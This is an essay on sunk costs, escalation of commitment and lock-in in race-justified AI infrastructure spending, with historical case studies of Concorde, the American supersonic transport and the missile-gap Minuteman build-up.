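# Sunk costs and lock-in in AI megaprojects and industrial policy justified by a race

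## Sunk costs, lock-in and the argument from an AI race

A sunk cost is money or effort that someone has already spent and cannot get back. Economists usually advise ignoring such costs, since no later choice can change them. People often fail to do so, a habit popularly called the "Concorde fallacy" after the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding despite its poor commercial prospects.

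The subject has returned with artificial intelligence (AI), as governments and companies commit very large sums to chip plants, data centers and research programs. *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or about 2 percent of the country's GDP. Much of the case for moving so fast is that a rival, usually China, will otherwise get there first. If that case weakens in three years, the half-finished plants, the loans and the payrolls will still be there, and somebody will have to decide whether to go on. They may not be free to stop, and even if they are, stopping would often be the wrong choice.

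The salvage value of a project is what its owner can still recover by stopping and then selling or reusing it. Under the forward-looking rule, the owner continues only if the remaining benefits exceed the remaining costs plus the salvage value. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one was responsible for starting it. Lock-in means that changing course has become so difficult, legally, financially or politically, that a project continues even though its rationale has failed. A program's constituency is the firms, workers, districts, agencies and lenders that gain from it and will defend it. Course correction means stopping, shrinking, slowing or redirecting a program after its rationale has changed.

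### The forward-looking rule in numbers

Suppose a project costs 100. It will be worth 150 if its rationale holds, 40 if the rationale fails, and nothing if it is left unfinished. After spending *s*, the owner learns that the rationale has failed. Finishing would cost another 100 − *s* and bring in 40. The owner should therefore finish if 40 > 100 − *s*, or *s* > 60, and stop if *s* is less than 60.

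| Spent when the news arrives | Still to pay | Worth if finished | Better choice | Final loss if the owner stops | Final loss if the owner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 40 | Stop | 30 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | 40 | Stop | 50 | 60 |
| 70 | 30 | 40 | Finish | 70 | 60 |
| 90 | 10 | 40 | Finish | 90 | 60 |

An owner who continues after spending 30 wastes another 30. Continuing after spending 50 wastes only 10, and beyond 60 it wastes nothing, because continuing is then the right decision. The charge of sunk-cost fallacy is therefore weakest against nearly finished projects, even though they have the largest sunk costs.

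If the bad news comes at the end of the first year in both cases, a cautious owner who has spent 30 stops and loses 30, while a hurried owner who has spent 70 finishes and loses 60. Neither has reasoned badly about sunk costs. The hurried owner loses twice as much because of the extra spending before the news came. If the two outcomes were equally likely at the start, the cautious plan had an expected gain of 10 and the hurried plan an expected loss of 5. These figures assume that speed has no value in itself, which a race argument denies.

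Salvage value, by contrast, favors stopping. If stopping would recover 20, the break-even point moves from 60 to 80. If the owner can always sell the project for half of what has been spent on it, selling beats finishing at every stage, because even the completed project would sell for 50 and is worth only 40 to its owner. The decision to finish a data center therefore depends a good deal on whether another tenant wants the building, the chips and the power connection.

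Fast spending can also be a tactic. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, quoted a nuclear-industry executive who expected companies to start building new plants quietly. By the time anyone challenged a license, the builders would already have put up "a million tons of steel and concrete", and the executive thought that nobody sensible would halt the work then. Arkes and Blumer called this reasoning irrational. By the arithmetic above, the executive may well have been right, because a government that weighed only future costs and benefits would also finish a plant once enough of it was built.

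### What the experiments found

The psychologist Barry Staw ran the founding experiment on escalation in 1976, with 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois. Each played a financial officer of a hypothetical company with $10 million of research money to give to one of two divisions. Some students chose the division themselves, while others learned that a previous officer had chosen it. All then read figures showing that the chosen division had since done well or badly, and split a further $20 million between the two. The students who had chosen a division and seen it do badly gave it about $13 million, more than any other group. Staw concluded that people invested more to justify their earlier decisions.

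That finding has held up only in part. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment with 400 American online participants and the original materials. Personal responsibility still mattered, as participants who had made the first choice gave the division $8.4 million after bad results and $11.5 million after good ones, while those who had inherited it gave $7.0 million and $9.0 million. But both groups gave less after bad results, whereas Staw's students had given more. The drop was larger among those who had made the first choice ($3.1 million, against $2.0 million for the rest). FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an atlas entry on the original study, records two other replications, one with mixed results and one that failed.

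Arkes and Blumer studied sunk costs more directly, and their best-known test used real money. They had Ohio University's theater randomly charge its first 60 season-ticket buyers the full price of $15, or a discounted $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, the full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests, because each group had fewer than 20 people after the researchers excluded those who came as couples, and price made no significant difference over the whole season.

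Their questionnaires gave starker numbers. Students imagined running an airline company that was developing a plane invisible to radar, while a competitor had just started selling a faster and cheaper one. When the company had already spent most of a $10 million budget and had a tenth left to pay, 41 of 48 students chose to finish. When the company had spent nothing and an employee proposed using a last $1 million to build the plane, only 10 of 60 agreed. Arkes and Blumer then checked whether students in the second case had simply expected a shoddier plane for $1 million, by raising the price to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes. (That change removed one difference between the stories and introduced another, since the second group now had ten times as much still to pay.)

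A follow-up is more relevant to public programs. Students who had already sunk money into the plane put its chance of financial success at 41 percent on average, compared with 34 percent among those who had not. The forward-looking rule depends on forecasts, so a manager can apply it faithfully and still go wrong if having paid makes the forecast more optimistic.

Researchers are less sure why people behave this way. Arkes and Blumer thought people mainly wanted to avoid appearing wasteful, and Zhu and Feldman, in *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, reproduced two of three later studies on that theme. Another explanation draws on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's description of how people weigh gains and losses. In this theory, each further loss hurts less than the one before it, so someone who has already lost a lot is less bothered by new losses and finds a chance of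 recovery very attractive.

Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, pooled about 100 measured effects and found an average sunk-cost effect of 0.50 standard deviations, which counts as moderate. For decisions about continuing or stopping a project, the average was 0.44. Individual results varied widely. In a large field experiment in Zambia, for instance, the price households had paid for a water purifier made no difference to how much they used it. Training in economics did not significantly reduce the effect. Time weakened the effect for tickets, because people gradually forgot what they had paid, but in decisions about projects the effect was larger when a long time separated the first investment from the next.

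Economists who test the idea with their own methods have found less evidence for it. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, had participants start a project and then choose whether to continue it, and found no standard sunk-cost bias. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, found that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and when they had made the first investment themselves, which is closer to Staw's account.

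The most convincing evidence from outside the laboratory comes from mergers. When an acquirer pays with a fixed number of its own shares, the final price moves with the stock market between signing and closing. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel 2025) isolates the part of that change caused by the overall market, which is unrelated to the quality of the acquired business. An increase in this market-driven price change from the 25th to the 75th percentile reduced the rate at which acquirers later sold the business by 8 to 9 percent. Market swings that could not have affected the price did not predict these sales. The effect shrank by 30 to 50 percent after the chief executive who made the deal left, and it was weaker in companies short of money.

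So the bias is real, moderate in size, and tied to particular people. It could tip a close decision, but it is unlikely to explain by itself why a government would keep a program going through several changes of administration.

### When a sunk cost is worth respecting

In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010), the economists R. Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon went further, arguing that reacting to past spending is often rational. They gave three kinds of reason. First, when nobody knows how much effort a project needs, the effort already spent is evidence of how much remains, though it may mean either that the end is near or that the problem is harder than anyone thought. Second, a partner known for abandoning projects will find fewer partners next time. Third, money and time are limited, so someone who has spent most of them on one approach may not have enough left for the alternative,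 even if it would have been the better choice at the start.

Each of these is a claim about the future, so the forward-looking rule covers it. If canceling a chip plant would make suppliers wary of the next government contract, that wariness counts against stopping. But it is hard to measure, so an official who wants to continue for other reasons can always cite the country's credibility, and a skeptic has no figure to dispute the claim with.

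### How programs acquire defenders

Political scientists have a different explanation for programs that outlast their purpose, one that doesn't require anyone to have made a mistake. Paul Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) describes it as policy feedback, the way a policy changes the politics that produced it. The people a new program pays gain a reason to organize and the money to do it. The program also creates an agency whose staff know the subject better than their critics do. People outside government then make plans that depend on the program: a supplier builds next to the plant, a college trains technicians, a town borrows against future tax receipts. Although nobody started the program for the sake of these commitments, they make it harder to end.

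Projects also tend to survive because their benefits are concentrated while their costs are spread widely. A plant that costs each taxpayer a few dollars may provide each of its workers with a whole career, so the workers will write to their senator. A contractor that spreads its suppliers over many districts gains the support of many legislators.

In the essay *sunk cost*, the writer Gwern Branwen points out that the politicians and officials who keep a failing national project alive did not spend their own money on it. The nation bears the sunk cost, while they would bear the embarrassment and the lost jobs if the project closed, so continuing can be quite sensible for them even when it looks like a fallacy. Arkes and Blumer's own example fits this reading. In 1981 Senator Jeremiah Denton said that ending the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway with $1.1 billion already invested would be an "unconscionable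 mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Denton represented Alabama, which the waterway crosses. Arkes and Blumer conceded that the waterway's supporters might have had other motives, but took the choice of words as a sign that senators thought an appeal to sunk costs would be persuasive.

### Four sources of lock-in

A project that runs on after its rationale has failed may do so for any of four reasons, and they call for different remedies.

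The psychological cause is reluctance to admit a mistake. Guenzel's study of mergers suggests that, if this is the cause, support for the project should weaken when the person responsible leaves. If a new minister with no stake in the original decision defends the program just as hard, the cause is probably something else.

A contract still binds a company or government after its leaders change. A company may owe rent on a data center for fifteen years, or a government may owe a contractor a termination fee larger than the next year's bill. Some terms, such as a backstop, make exit harder. A backstop is a promise by a government or another company to cover a borrower's debts if the borrower cannot, so whoever gives it has an interest in keeping the borrower's project alive. Milestones, gates and clawbacks make exit easier. A milestone is a defined result that the recipient must show before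 the next payment. A gate is a decision point at which a program ends or shrinks unless someone with authority approves its next stage. A clawback is a right to recover money already paid if the recipient does not deliver. All of these terms are easiest to negotiate before any money is paid.

Political lock-in comes from the constituency. It leaves public evidence in votes, lobbying, and laws that require an agency to keep buying something it has asked to stop buying. This kind of lock-in can continue after the contracts expire.

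The fourth source is the low cost of finishing, as with the owner who has spent 70. Continuing is correct in this case, but the earlier decision to spend so much before learning whether the rationale would hold deserves scrutiny. This case is easy to confuse with the psychological one because the people involved use the same words. An official who says "we've come too far to stop now" may be expressing a bias or a sound calculation, and the only way to tell is to compare the remaining cost with the remaining value.

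In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) list path dependencies, in which early choices constrain later ones, among the ways AI's spread could amplify environmental harm.

### The argument from a race

According to the race argument, a rival will soon gain a decisive lead, so a country must commit money now. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made this argument unusually bluntly in its November 2024 annual report. It recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at all mental work. The Commission wanted the executive branch to have broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating.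 Multiyear authority appeals to anyone in a hurry because it spares a program the yearly fight over funds, but that fight also gives Congress a chance to stop the program.

The White House used the same framing in July 2025 in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan compared the contest to the space race and argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. Much of the plan concerns construction, including faster permits for data centers, a bigger electricity grid, and chip plants in the United States. At the summit where he announced the plan, President Trump promised to use "every tool at our disposal" to give the country the world's most powerful AI infrastructure.

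Phillips-Robins and colleagues offer a more careful version of the argument. They write that the United States held almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, but that grid capacity, permitting and local opposition threaten its lead. They argue that the countries that host the build-out will shape how people use AI and what values it reflects, and that an authoritarian lead would bring repression, military dominance and a higher risk of accidents. They also argue that the benefits of speed compound, because a company with more computing power today builds better models, which bring in revenue and help to develop the next generation. They estimate that a year's delay costs a mid-sized American data center about 5.5 percent of its lifetime value. Their conclusions are still milder than the Commission's. They write that the need is "not for an overall acceleration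 in the AI buildout" but for democracies to stay ahead in relative terms, and they advise governments against spending scarce public money on subsidies for such a profitable industry.

Brian Chen criticizes the policy more broadly in *The Big AI State*, a 2026 policy brief for the research institute Data & Society. Chen describes an administration that talks of deregulation while practicing large-scale industrial policy. The government "derisks" data centers, in Chen's term, by easing environmental review, opening federal land and offering financial support. In green energy, governments have used such measures to attract private money that would otherwise stay away. Data centers already had plenty of private money, so Chen reads the policy as an effort to keep it flowing by making returns more certain. Chen also reports an estimate that American growth in the first half of 2025 would have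 been 0.1 percent a year without investment in data centers and information technology. If that is even roughly right, any government that hopes to be re-elected has a reason to support the build-out. Chen wants the state to use the same powers for workers and communities rather than withdraw.

Part of this critique is already out of date. Chen cited a J.P. Morgan estimate that AI products must earn $650 billion a year, indefinitely, to give investors a 10 percent return on a projected $5 trillion investment. He doubted that the revenue would come, since few people paid for AI. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached a combined $100 billion in annualized revenue, according to a count by the writer Benjamin Todd. That is still far short of $650 billion, but it shows that customers will pay for AI. Chen's point about who gains from keeping the boom going does not depend on the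 revenue figures.

### Four ways the rationale could fail

Together, these texts rest on four premises, any of which could be wrong: powerful AI is coming soon, computing power largely decides who gets it, the rival is also racing to get it, and getting it first is worth the risks of rushing.

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability are called timelines, and short timelines put that within a few years. If it takes longer, chips bought now will be old by the decisive years. Buildings and power lines hold their value better, so the sensible response would probably be to slow chip purchases and keep the sites.

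Computing power might also matter less than the builders assume, for instance because better methods get the same results from far fewer chips. That would undermine the claim that the country with the most hardware wins, which is the argument for spending public money. Data centers would still have uses, and cheaper AI could even raise demand for them.

China may not be racing as assumed. It could be behind, focused on spreading existing AI through its economy, or building fast mainly because America is. In the last case, each country treats the other's spending as evidence of a race, so a program can create the threat used to justify it.

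Finally, AI could become dangerous enough that developing it more slowly would be better. An accident or a loss of control might be worse as AI comes closer to matching people at every kind of work, and a lead of a few months may not be worth much to a country that cannot control the AI it has built.

As of late 2026 the first of these failures looks less likely than it did. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Todd's own forecast, bolder than most, was that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September. Past underestimates do not rule out a stall, but the correction a government has to make may well be to slow down despite success. The literature on sunk costs barely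 covers that case, since its examples are nearly all failures.

In the worked example, suppose the project succeeds commercially and will be worth 150 to its owner, but running it at full speed puts a burden of 110 on everyone else. It is then worth 40 to society as a whole, and the public's break-even point stays at 60. The owner still stands to gain 150, so will want to finish however little has been spent. This disagreement involves no sunk-cost bias. Both sides consider only future costs and benefits, but the owner leaves out the burden on others. Support for finishing is strong because the asset is valuable. A finished data center can, however, do other work or run under stricter limits, so redirecting it may achieve most of what cancellation would at a fraction of the cost.

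### A test for lock-in

To call a program locked in, one has to establish more than that it cost too much or that its original purpose disappeared. Four questions have to be answered in order:

1. When did the rationale weaken, and what could the people in charge have known at that date?
2. From that date on, would stopping, shrinking, slowing or redirecting the program have been better under the forward-looking rule, with salvage value counted?
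3. Did the program stay on its old course anyway?
4. If so, what held it there: psychology, contracts or politics?

Lock-in is a fault only if the answers to the second and third questions are both yes. If the answer to the second is no, finishing was right, and any mistake was in how fast money was spent early on. If the answer to the third is no, somebody corrected the course, and it is worth finding out what allowed them to.

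The second question is harder because it requires an estimate of what the program would still have delivered, and the people best placed to make that estimate usually worked on the program. Evidence from the time, such as audits, budget requests and dissenting reports, is a better guide to whether a decision was sound than the eventual outcome, which also depends on luck. Stopping can also be a mistake. An owner who cancels after spending 70, to show that sunk costs do not sway them, ends up 10 worse off than if they had finished.

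## Concorde and the American supersonic airliner

In November 1962 Britain and France agreed to build an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound. In June 1963 President Kennedy committed the United States to building a faster one. Officials on each side used the other's aircraft as a reason to hurry, and both programs had trouble with cost, noise and finding customers. Congress ended the American program in 1971, before any of its aircraft had flown. Concorde entered service in 1976, although a British government had tried to withdraw from the project in 1964.

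### A treaty without an exit

The British Cabinet knew from the start that Concorde's economics were poor. *Concorde* (Owen, 2002) collects the Cabinet papers and the recollections of people who worked on the project. A committee under R. A. Butler, the deputy prime minister, reported in November 1962 that the case could not rest on "normal expectations of an economic return". It estimated that development would cost £150 million, give or take £20 million, and expected sales of well under 170 aircraft. Neither the manufacturers nor BOAC, the state airline, would risk their own money. Supporters cited national prestige, the chance to catch up with American industry, and Britain's hope of joining the European Economic Community. An official who was present remembered Prime Minister Harold Macmillan settling the matter by saying that he would not let President de Gaulle do it alone.

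The commitment grew while officials were still drafting it. In July 1962 the draft agreement covered only further studies, for which the Treasury allowed £50,000. By early November it covered the design of an aircraft, and by the signing on November 29 it covered both design and production. The final text, published as the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (1963), has seven short articles. They split the work, spending and sales revenue equally and set up a committee of officials to supervise, but include no cost ceiling or provision for withdrawal.

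The British deliberately left an exit clause out of the Concorde agreement with France. Eileen Denza, then a junior Foreign Office lawyer, recalled that when her colleagues pointed out how unusual this was, they were told that the French usually backed out. Peter Thorneycroft, the minister who did most of the negotiating, told an official that partners could not begin such a large venture by planning for its end. Aubrey Jones, who had first proposed the partnership to France in 1959, had another motive. He was tired of the Treasury cancelling aircraft and thought a joint project would be harder for it to cancel.

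Later governments kept the arrangement. When a member of Parliament asked whether ministers would seek a right to leave it on three months' notice, the government answered only "No" (Hansard, *Anglo-French Concorde Agreement*).

### The price of leaving

Concorde's estimated cost had reached £275 million by June 1964, according to The National Archives' *Briefing notes for the Prime Minister* (1964). A Labour government took office that October and announced within ten days that it wanted to "re-examine urgently" the project, which it meant to cancel. Roy Jenkins, the new Minister of Aviation, told the House of Commons that the treaty did not provide for indemnities if either side ended it (Hansard, 1964). Privately, the government's law officers were advising that France could sue at the International Court in The Hague, that Britain would lose, and that damages might reach £200 million.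 The government dropped its plan to cancel in January 1965.

Denza, who did the research behind the figure, explained that Britain would have had to compensate France for whatever the withdrawal cost it. That would have been roughly Britain's unpaid half of the bill. Leaving would therefore have cost Britain at most about as much as staying, and possibly very little, but Britain would have had no aircraft at the end. The choice depended on how likely France was to sue and win.

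Witnesses disagree about whether France would have sued if Britain had pulled out of Concorde. Handel Davies, a British official close to his French counterparts, had no doubt that it would have. Jenkins later heard strong but unverifiable hints that the French government would have accepted cancellation if Britain had held out a little longer. M. J. Michell, who joined the Concorde staff in 1969, came to believe that France's lawyers had expected to lose.

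The Cabinet minutes of January 1968 contain enough figures to apply the forward-looking rule. Canceling would have saved about £200 million, but the government would have owed about £50 million to British firms and perhaps another £200 million in damages. If *p* is the chance of paying the full damages, the expected saving from canceling immediately was 150 − 200*p* million pounds. On money alone, canceling was better than finishing the project as long as *p* was below 75%.

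Ministers could instead agree with France on a minimum number of firm orders and leave in 1969 if the orders did not come. The Attorney-General expected the court to side with Britain in that case. Waiting would cost another £100 million and leave a saving of £50 million after payments to the firms, so it was better than stopping at once if the chance of losing an immediate case was above one in two. The Attorney-General thought Britain would probably lose an immediate case, so the Cabinet's decision to wait was reasonable, provided that Britain left if the orders did not come.

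In 1968, Anthony Wedgwood Benn, Britain's Minister of Technology, got the French to agree on what would count as a fundamental change in the project's circumstances. But Concorde first flew in March 1969, and the flight's success influenced the Attorney-General's advice two weeks later on the chances of canceling, according to FlightGlobal's *How Concorde's flight impeded UK axe*.

### Costs, aircraft and sales

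The development estimates that Owen and the National Archives brief record rose at every review.

| Date | Estimated cost of development |
|---|---|
| 1959 | £75–95 million |
| November 1962 | £150–170 million |
| June 1964 | £275 million |
| June 1966 | about £500 million |
| July 1967 | £550–600 million |
| Final cost | about £1,100 million |

These figures are not adjusted for inflation, which accounts for much of the rise along with devaluation and design changes. But some of the rise was predictable. In 1967 Peter Champion, an analyst at the British Aircraft Corporation, compared Concorde with earlier projects and forecast that it would weigh 400,000 pounds, close to the eventual 405,000. By his own account, his cost forecasts were also much closer than anyone else's, and his managing director phoned and told him to tear the paper up, though the director later changed his mind. This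 resembles the experiment in which students who had already sunk money into a plane rated its chances more highly, but an employer with a contract to protect has other reasons to dislike bad news.

Including production, Concorde cost the two governments more than £1,700 million, of which British taxpayers paid about £880 million. The manufacturers built 16 production aircraft and four prototypes and pre-production models. Airlines had reserved places in the queue for 74 aircraft, but the head of the British Aircraft Corporation called these reservations "phoney orders". Only the two national airlines bought any. BOAC ordered five and Air France four. Each finished with seven because the governments gave them the unsold aircraft, and in 1979 Britain let its airline write off the purchase cost.

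By early 1974 a joint committee of British and French officials had concluded that the market for Concorde had virtually disappeared. Britain's Conservative government decided to cancel if France would agree, but then lost an election. In July Harold Wilson, who was prime minister again, and President Giscard d'Estaing agreed in about 15 minutes that honor required them to finish the 16 aircraft already in hand, but no more. This was partly a change of course, since the manufacturers had wanted to build 60. Financially, even finishing the 16 was probably a mistake. British Airways, BOAC's successor, feared that flying them would make its financial results considerably worse, so a finished Concorde might have had negative value to its main customer.

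### The American program

President Kennedy announced the American supersonic airliner program in June 1963, a day after Pan American ordered Concordes (Bell, 1974, *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*). The Stanford Research Institute, which supplied the government's market estimates, had found "no economic justification" for the program. According to *The Supersonic Transport* (2019), a history of scientists' part in the dispute, officials realized that the technology was premature but thought they could not avoid international competition.

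Kennedy at least planned for failure. He promised that the government's share would "in no event" exceed $750 million, as Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast* reports. He also said that unsolvable technical problems, poor economics, or sonic booms the public would not tolerate could justify redirecting or ending the program. A sonic boom is the shock wave from an aircraft flying faster than sound, which people hear as an explosion along the whole supersonic part of the route.

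These safeguards had little effect. In 1964 the Johnson administration raised the federal share of development costs from 75 to 90 percent. The Federal Aviation Agency ran a design competition, which Boeing won at the end of 1966 with a wing that changed its angle in flight. The wing machinery proved too heavy, and Boeing abandoned it in 1968. By then the design weight had grown from the 350,000 pounds in Kennedy's proposal to 750,000, and the sonic boom expected during acceleration exceeded the level that the proposal had compared to close-range thunder. The physicist Richard Garwin later testified that the agency relaxed its specifications whenever Boeing failed to meet them.

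In 1964 the Federal Aviation Agency had already produced weaker sonic booms over Oklahoma City, eight times a day for five months. 73 percent of the residents it polled thought they could learn to live with the booms, but more than 15,000 people complained.

President Nixon ordered two reviews in 1969. One group of officials doubted that the American aircraft could compete with ordinary jets, found its noise intolerable, and concluded that the threat from Concorde was not emerging. A panel of outside experts under Garwin recommended ending government support. All three of Kennedy's dangers had come true, and the race looked less urgent. Nixon went ahead that September anyway, saying he wanted the country to keep its lead in air transport, and Congress gave him $85 million for the year.

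### The votes in Congress

A few members of Congress, including Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin, had tried to cut the program's funds since 1963 and had always lost. Organized opposition outside Congress began in 1967, when William Shurcliff, who worked at a physics laboratory run by Harvard and MIT, helped found the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. He ran it from home in the evenings, and it grew to about 4,000 members. By 1970 a strong environmental movement had joined the opposition, and fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth Galbraith, had publicly opposed the program.

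Opponents also countered the political advantage that a program usually gets from concentrated benefits. The Department of Transportation had sent every member of Congress a map of the subcontracts each state could expect. The economist George Eads responded with a map showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they would get back in contracts.

In May 1970 supporters of the aircraft won a procedural vote in the House by only 176 to 162. In December the Senate voted 52 to 41 to remove its funding. House and Senate negotiators then put $210 million back into the transportation budget. Opponents held up the whole budget until Congress agreed to fund the aircraft only through March 1971 and then vote on it separately from other transportation spending.

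On March 18, 1971, the House voted 215 to 204 against further funds for the American supersonic airliner, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back*. Six days later the Senate refused, by 51 to 46, to restore the $134 million that the League of Conservation Voters' *1971 Scorecard Vote* (1971) lists for continued work on two prototypes. Nixon had lobbied hard for the program, but 17 Republican senators voted against him, as Time's *How the SST Died* reported. In May the House reversed its vote, but the Senate rejected the program again, by 58 to 37. It then approved termination payments to the manufacturers and airlines by 92 to 3, according to Press' *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971). The government had spent nearly $1 billion. According to HistoryLink, the cancellation led to 7,500 layoffs in Boeing's home region.

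Under the forward-looking rule, the case for stopping in March 1971 was strong. The next $134 million would not have turned the two test aircraft into a commercial product, and the government had promised that the airliner would not fly supersonically over the United States. But the case had been nearly as strong in September 1969, when Nixon had both reviews. Congress then provided $85 million for that fiscal year and nine more months of funding at a rate of $210 million a year, so the delay cost roughly $240 million.

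### Why only one program stopped

National prestige cannot explain the difference, because leaders in all three countries appealed to it. Both aircraft also had strong political support. Boeing could rely on Washington State's two senators, Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson, who had a say over billions of dollars of other members' projects. Concorde had the support of factory workers in Bristol, where Benn was a local member of Parliament. The test pilot Brian Trubshaw remembered a mass meeting there at which Benn received a note saying "your job depends on us and we depend on you".

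Opponents were active in Britain as well. An official recalled that about 90 percent of the questions in one parliamentary committee on Concorde were hostile. But British opponents had no equivalent of the American vote, in which the program ended unless both houses of Congress approved more money. Sir Philip Jones, who worked on Concorde from 1967 to 1973, said that ministers considered canceling it every three to six months. It continued unless they decided to cancel it. Owen writes that Concorde's internal cost reviews "served to monitor, but not to control", and the same was true of the ministers' reviews.

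The American government could also estimate what it would cost to withdraw, whereas Britain's cost depended on a lawsuit that might never happen. A document from GAO, Congress's audit office, explains that the American contracts let the government end the work for its own convenience if it refunded the contractors' share of the costs.

Stopping the American program probably took both a yearly vote on its funding and a campaign capable of winning that vote. Congress had approved the money throughout the 1960s, often by wide margins. Bell, who surveyed members of Congress afterward, concluded that neither the environmental nor the economic opposition could have won alone.

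Lucky timing also helped the Americans stop. When Congress ended the American project, Concorde had been flying for two years and Boeing had not yet completed a prototype. The failure of the movable wing had slowed American spending while evidence about noise and costs came in. Some European participants blamed hasty decisions on the need to stay ahead of the Americans. The Europeans were like the hurried owner who has already spent 70 when the bad news arrives.

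Concorde won the race but did not gain a market. Airlines had reserved both aircraft largely because they feared what their competitors would do, and Concorde's prospects worsened after the American cancellation. Pan American gave up its options in January 1973, and the other foreign airlines followed.

### Was finishing Concorde defensible?

The diplomatic case for staying in Concorde was that leaving would damage Britain's reputation as a partner and its chances of joining the European Community. Burke Trend, the Cabinet Secretary, took this seriously in 1966. A year later he was less sure, and wrote of French opposition to British membership that "Carrying on certainly has not made it any better!" France then vetoed the application. British diplomats did warn in January 1968 that most of the other five member governments would react badly to a withdrawal, which would have been a real future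 harm. Yet Britain left the government partnership behind Airbus, the European airliner project, in 1969, so its ministers did not always put a reputation for reliability first. France had itself withdrawn from a joint military aircraft project without paying damages.

The industrial case is stronger, at least for France. Toulouse, a collection of huts on an airfield before Concorde, became the center of European airliner production, and the French engineer Henri Perrier said that the project had taught the two countries' engineers to trust each other. For Britain, Concorde may have had the opposite effect. Michell called British government participation in Airbus a casualty of Concorde, and that participation took ten years to resume. Another former official, John McEnery, replied that the money had gone to a very successful Rolls-Royce engine, and that the British firm Hawker Siddeley had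 stayed in Airbus with German funding. *Perfidious Albion?*, a study based on British government archives, also attributes the withdrawal mainly to the state of British industry at the time. Either way, France and Germany had gone ahead with Airbus by 1969, so its success is a poor argument for continuing Concorde in 1974.

The remaining justification for Concorde is prestige. Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs* suggests that the prestige may have been worth the cost, partly because Concorde erased the memory of Britain's failed Comet jet. Nobody can disprove this, but £880 million is a lot to pay for a benefit that ministers never tried to measure.

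### The "Concorde fallacy"

The phrase goes back to a 1976 paper in *Nature* by the biologists Richard Dawkins and Tamsin Carlisle. They criticized Robert Trivers's argument that a parent who has invested more in its young is less likely to desert them. They objected that natural selection should favor parents that respond to what they stand to gain or lose in the future, regardless of past investment, and compared the mistake to continuing Concorde because of the money already spent.

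The comparison fits the history only loosely. Most of the ministers who kept Concorde going had inherited it, and many wanted to be rid of it, so they had little need to justify an earlier choice of their own. Their papers discuss damages, allies, jobs and technology, all of which concern the future. Michell remembered a constant feeling that all would be well if the project could get over the next hump, which sounds more like the fallacy. Still, the main obstacle to cancelling it until 1969 was a contract that the British had deliberately made hard to leave. Trend suggested in his 1966 brief that future agreements of this kind should set a cost ceiling, so that the partners could reconsider if costs rose too far.

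## The missile gap and the Minuteman build-up

The supersonic airliner programmes competed against real aircraft, whereas the forecast behind the American missile build-up of the early 1960s proved wrong. The build-up may therefore be a better comparison for the race argument now made for AI. From 1957 to 1961 American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) within a few years. Politicians called the expected Soviet lead the "missile gap". In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and even that was too high. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

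### Forecasts without evidence

The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In December, the United States estimated that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). The August 1958 estimate moved the date to 1961 or 1962. *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, as that estimate is titled in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States*, acknowledged in a footnote that the figure of 500 had been chosen arbitrarily, to illustrate what Soviet industry could do.

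According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, the number 500 came from an earlier scare about bombers. The CIA reprinted his account in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. In July 1955 American attachés counted 28 long-range Bison bombers at a Moscow air show, and Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. They used the factory's floor space to forecast some 500 bombers by the early 1960s, assuming that a second factory would follow. CIA economists then noticed that the tail numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29, so the factory was building bombers in batches of five rather than the ten the forecast required. By Kaplan's account, the Air Force then kept the 500 but changed "bombers" to "ICBMs", because everyone still assumed that Moscow wanted enough weapons to destroy America's bomber bases.

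The agencies could track Soviet test flights and saw fewer than they expected. A panel of outside experts had predicted 30 to 40 ICBM tests by mid-1959, but only 25 had taken place by August. The panel concluded that the Soviet program was "deliberate" and not a crash effort, though it still thought 400 to 500 missiles could be ready by late 1962.

Nobody had found an operational Soviet launch site. In the spring of 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected locations and could confirm only the test range. One CIA analyst calculated that a program of the predicted size would need up to 500,000 construction workers, which should have been hard to hide. His colleagues replied that U-2 spy planes had not yet photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. According to the CIA's own review, the agencies would have preferred to give no numbers, but defense planners needed them.

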